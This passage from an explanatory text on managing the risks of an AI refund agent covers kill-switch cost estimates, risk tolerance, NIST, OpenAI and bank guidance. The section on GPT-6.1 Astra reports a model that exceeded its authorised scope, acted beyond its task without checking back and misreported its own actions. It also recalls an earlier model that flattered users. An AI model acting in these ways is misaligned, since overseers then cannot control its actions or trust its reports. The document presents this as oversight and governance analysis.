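| Faults the software catches | None | 3.6 × $8,333 = $30,000 |
| Faults left to people | 4 × $37,500 = $150,000 | 0.4 × $37,500 = $15,000 |
| False stops | None | 88 × $500 = $44,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$89,000** |

The automatic stop saves about $61,000 a year, less the cost of building it. False stops are its largest expense, so the result depends heavily on what each one costs. The advantage ends at:

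($150,000 − $45,000) / 88 ≈ $1,200 per false stop

A retailer with a poor fallback could easily reach that figure in the week before Christmas. A retailer whose fixed rules and trained clerks cut the cost to $100 would pay under $9,000 a year for false stops and save about $96,000 in total.

The benefit also depends on the number of faults, each of which adds about $26,000. At $500 per false stop, the system pays for itself only if there are at least 1.7 faults a year on average. If the true average is four, about one year in eleven will have at most one fault. The automatic stop will look like a waste of money that year, and a manager looking for savings may want to remove it.

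The retailer can do better by using both thresholds, with an alert at 264 refunds and a pause at 280, which would nearly eliminate false stops. If the higher threshold still caught 90% of these large faults, the total would fall to about $45,000, plus the time clerks spend on alerts. The refunds manager should enter both thresholds as the new trigger. The comparison leaves out smaller faults, which would then depend on the clerks who answer the alerts. It also assumes that people never make a false stop, which makes the human arrangement look slightly better than it is.

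### Accepting or refusing what remains

With the new trigger, wrong refunds still cost about $45,000 a year. If the lower limit on refunds also catches 90% of its faults within an hour, refusing honest claims costs about $35,000. Hidden instructions add up to $60,000 and revealed addresses $15,000, so the residual risk comes to about $155,000 a year.

If the directors had decided in advance to tolerate $120,000, they should refuse to launch this version, and the owners would have to find another measure. Limiting refunds to $50 for new accounts, with a clerk deciding anything larger, would cut the most an attacker with 50 new accounts could take from $10,000 to $2,500. The total would fall to $110,000, but some honest new customers would wait longer for refunds. If no measure lowered the total enough, the agent could still propose decisions for clerks to approve.

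The tolerance has to be set first, because a team that has already calculated $155,000 will be tempted to set it at $160,000. Under the NIST framework, executives take responsibility for these decisions. This makes sense for the retailer too, since a product manager with a launch date to meet should not sign off alone.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

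Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

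Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts. This time it stopped a release because of test results. But the company was under unusual pressure to be careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It's hard to know whether OpenAI would have stopped the release over the same results without that pressure.

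A project can set a practical release threshold by comparing each new version with the one in use, since nobody has to work out what failure rate is acceptable in principle. The retailer could require a new version of its agent to do no worse than the old one on the saved claims. It also needs a fixed limit on failures, because if the current version is bad, every later version could be just as bad and still pass.

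OpenAI's written rules are less definite than the retailer's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. It's clear who decides, but "sufficiently" leaves them a lot of discretion. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because OpenAI has to judge the chance of harms that may never have occurred, while the retailer can count wrong payments.

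eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. On the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any further advanced training of this kind. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, about the risk of a whole system. This is an advantage over a register, where every hazard can have an owner and a test without anyone checking whether the list is complete. OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to make such an argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

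### The NIST framework

NIST's framework is the best-known general guidance in the United States. It divides risk management into four functions, which correspond closely to the retailer's plan:

| Function | What it covers | In the refund agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and an inventory of AI systems | Owners, tolerance and review dates |
| Map | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects | Hazards and ratings |
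| Measure | Tests and monitoring | Stress tests, release thresholds and hourly counts |
| Manage | Priorities, responses and recovery | Triggers, stops and fallbacks |

Item MANAGE 2.4, which covers kill switches, calls for working mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or results don't fit their intended use, and for people who understand that they are responsible for using them. The retailer's payment gate could meet the first part, but the retailer would still fail the second if the night clerk didn't know about the button.

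MANAGE 2.4 sets no threshold or deadline, so an organisation that takes a day to notice a fault could technically satisfy it. MEASURE 2.6 partly fills this gap by including response times among its safety metrics. Under that item, organisations should also show that the system can fail safely and that the residual risk is within their tolerance. Read literally, MANAGE 2.4 would not apply to an agent that faithfully carried out an unfair refund policy, because that is its intended use. The retailer's triggers should therefore respond to harm whatever its cause.

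Under the framework, organisations should also record the risks they can't or won't measure. For the refund agent, one of these is the danger to a customer if a violent former partner gets their address. The $30,000 in the register covers legal costs and the cost of notifying people, and the privacy officer should make sure nobody mistakes it for an estimate of the whole harm.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would probably affect the items on diverse teams and environmental impact more than those on testing and stopping, though the revision could go further.

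### Bank guidance and effective challenge

Banks have managed the risks of predictive models for much longer than most companies. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the main US guidance for banks, SR 11-7 from 2011, with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

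The most useful idea in it for other organisations is *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get those problems dealt with. O'Reilly's chapter, which draws on the older guidance, adds that reviewers should not have built the system. It also warns against judging them by the same criteria as developers, since this encourages them to work quickly rather than thoroughly.

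A red team has the expertise and often the independence for effective challenge, but it may lack the standing. Such challenge also includes checking whether the plan rests on guesses, which doesn't require an attack. A reviewer of the refund agent's plan might ask where the figure of four faults a year came from, or whether test claims from March are a good guide to December.

In most cases, the regulators expect a bank to validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people involved about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The retailer could adopt this rule for switching to a substitute when its supplier withdraws a model. The regulators also advise assessing models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. For example, if the refund agent and the translation software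 use the same language model, a single fault could disable the agent and part of its fallback.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore gets detailed advice on a model that scores loan applications, but only a general instruction to choose suitable controls for an agent that moves money. Independent review and validation before use would suit an agent at least as well as a loan model, though detailed rules for agents might go out of date quickly. The three regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI, according to a bulletin from one of them, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

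### A plan for a small organisation

A shop with 30 refund claims a day can't employ a head of security and a privacy officer. It also doesn't have to follow every part of any framework. NIST's playbook is a collection of suggested actions, and NIST tells users to take as many or as few as apply to them.

O'Reilly advises small organisations to cover a few essentials. Somebody who didn't develop the system should test it, somebody should check the legal obligations, and somebody should sign off important releases. O'Reilly particularly recommends an incident response plan, which costs little. The shop's owner can start one by answering some of its questions for a practice discussion, such as whether the shop can take the system offline, who would do it, what it would cost and which other work it would affect.

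The answers might fit on one page. The owner is responsible for everything, with the shop manager as deputy. No refund exceeds $100, and the agent can access only refunds. The off switch is the payment provider's setting that revokes the agent's key, and both people know how to use it. If the agent is off, they handle the claims themselves, which takes about 90 minutes a day at three minutes per claim.

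The shop's testing can be modest too. A relative could spend an afternoon trying to cheat the agent, and the owner could check its decisions on 100 difficult claims. If all 100 were independent and correct, the true failure rate on such claims could still be as high as 3%, or nearly one failure a day if every claim were difficult. That rate would be far too high for the large retailer, but the shop can tolerate it by holding the day's payments until evening, when the owner reads all 17 or so before releasing them. That is few enough to read properly, and the shop then doesn't need a statistical trigger, which would work badly on such small numbers.

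The owner should also ask whether the shop needs an agent. If fixed rules could approve 60% of the claims, a person could handle the other 12 in about 36 minutes a day. An agent might not save much of that time if someone has to check its payments every evening.
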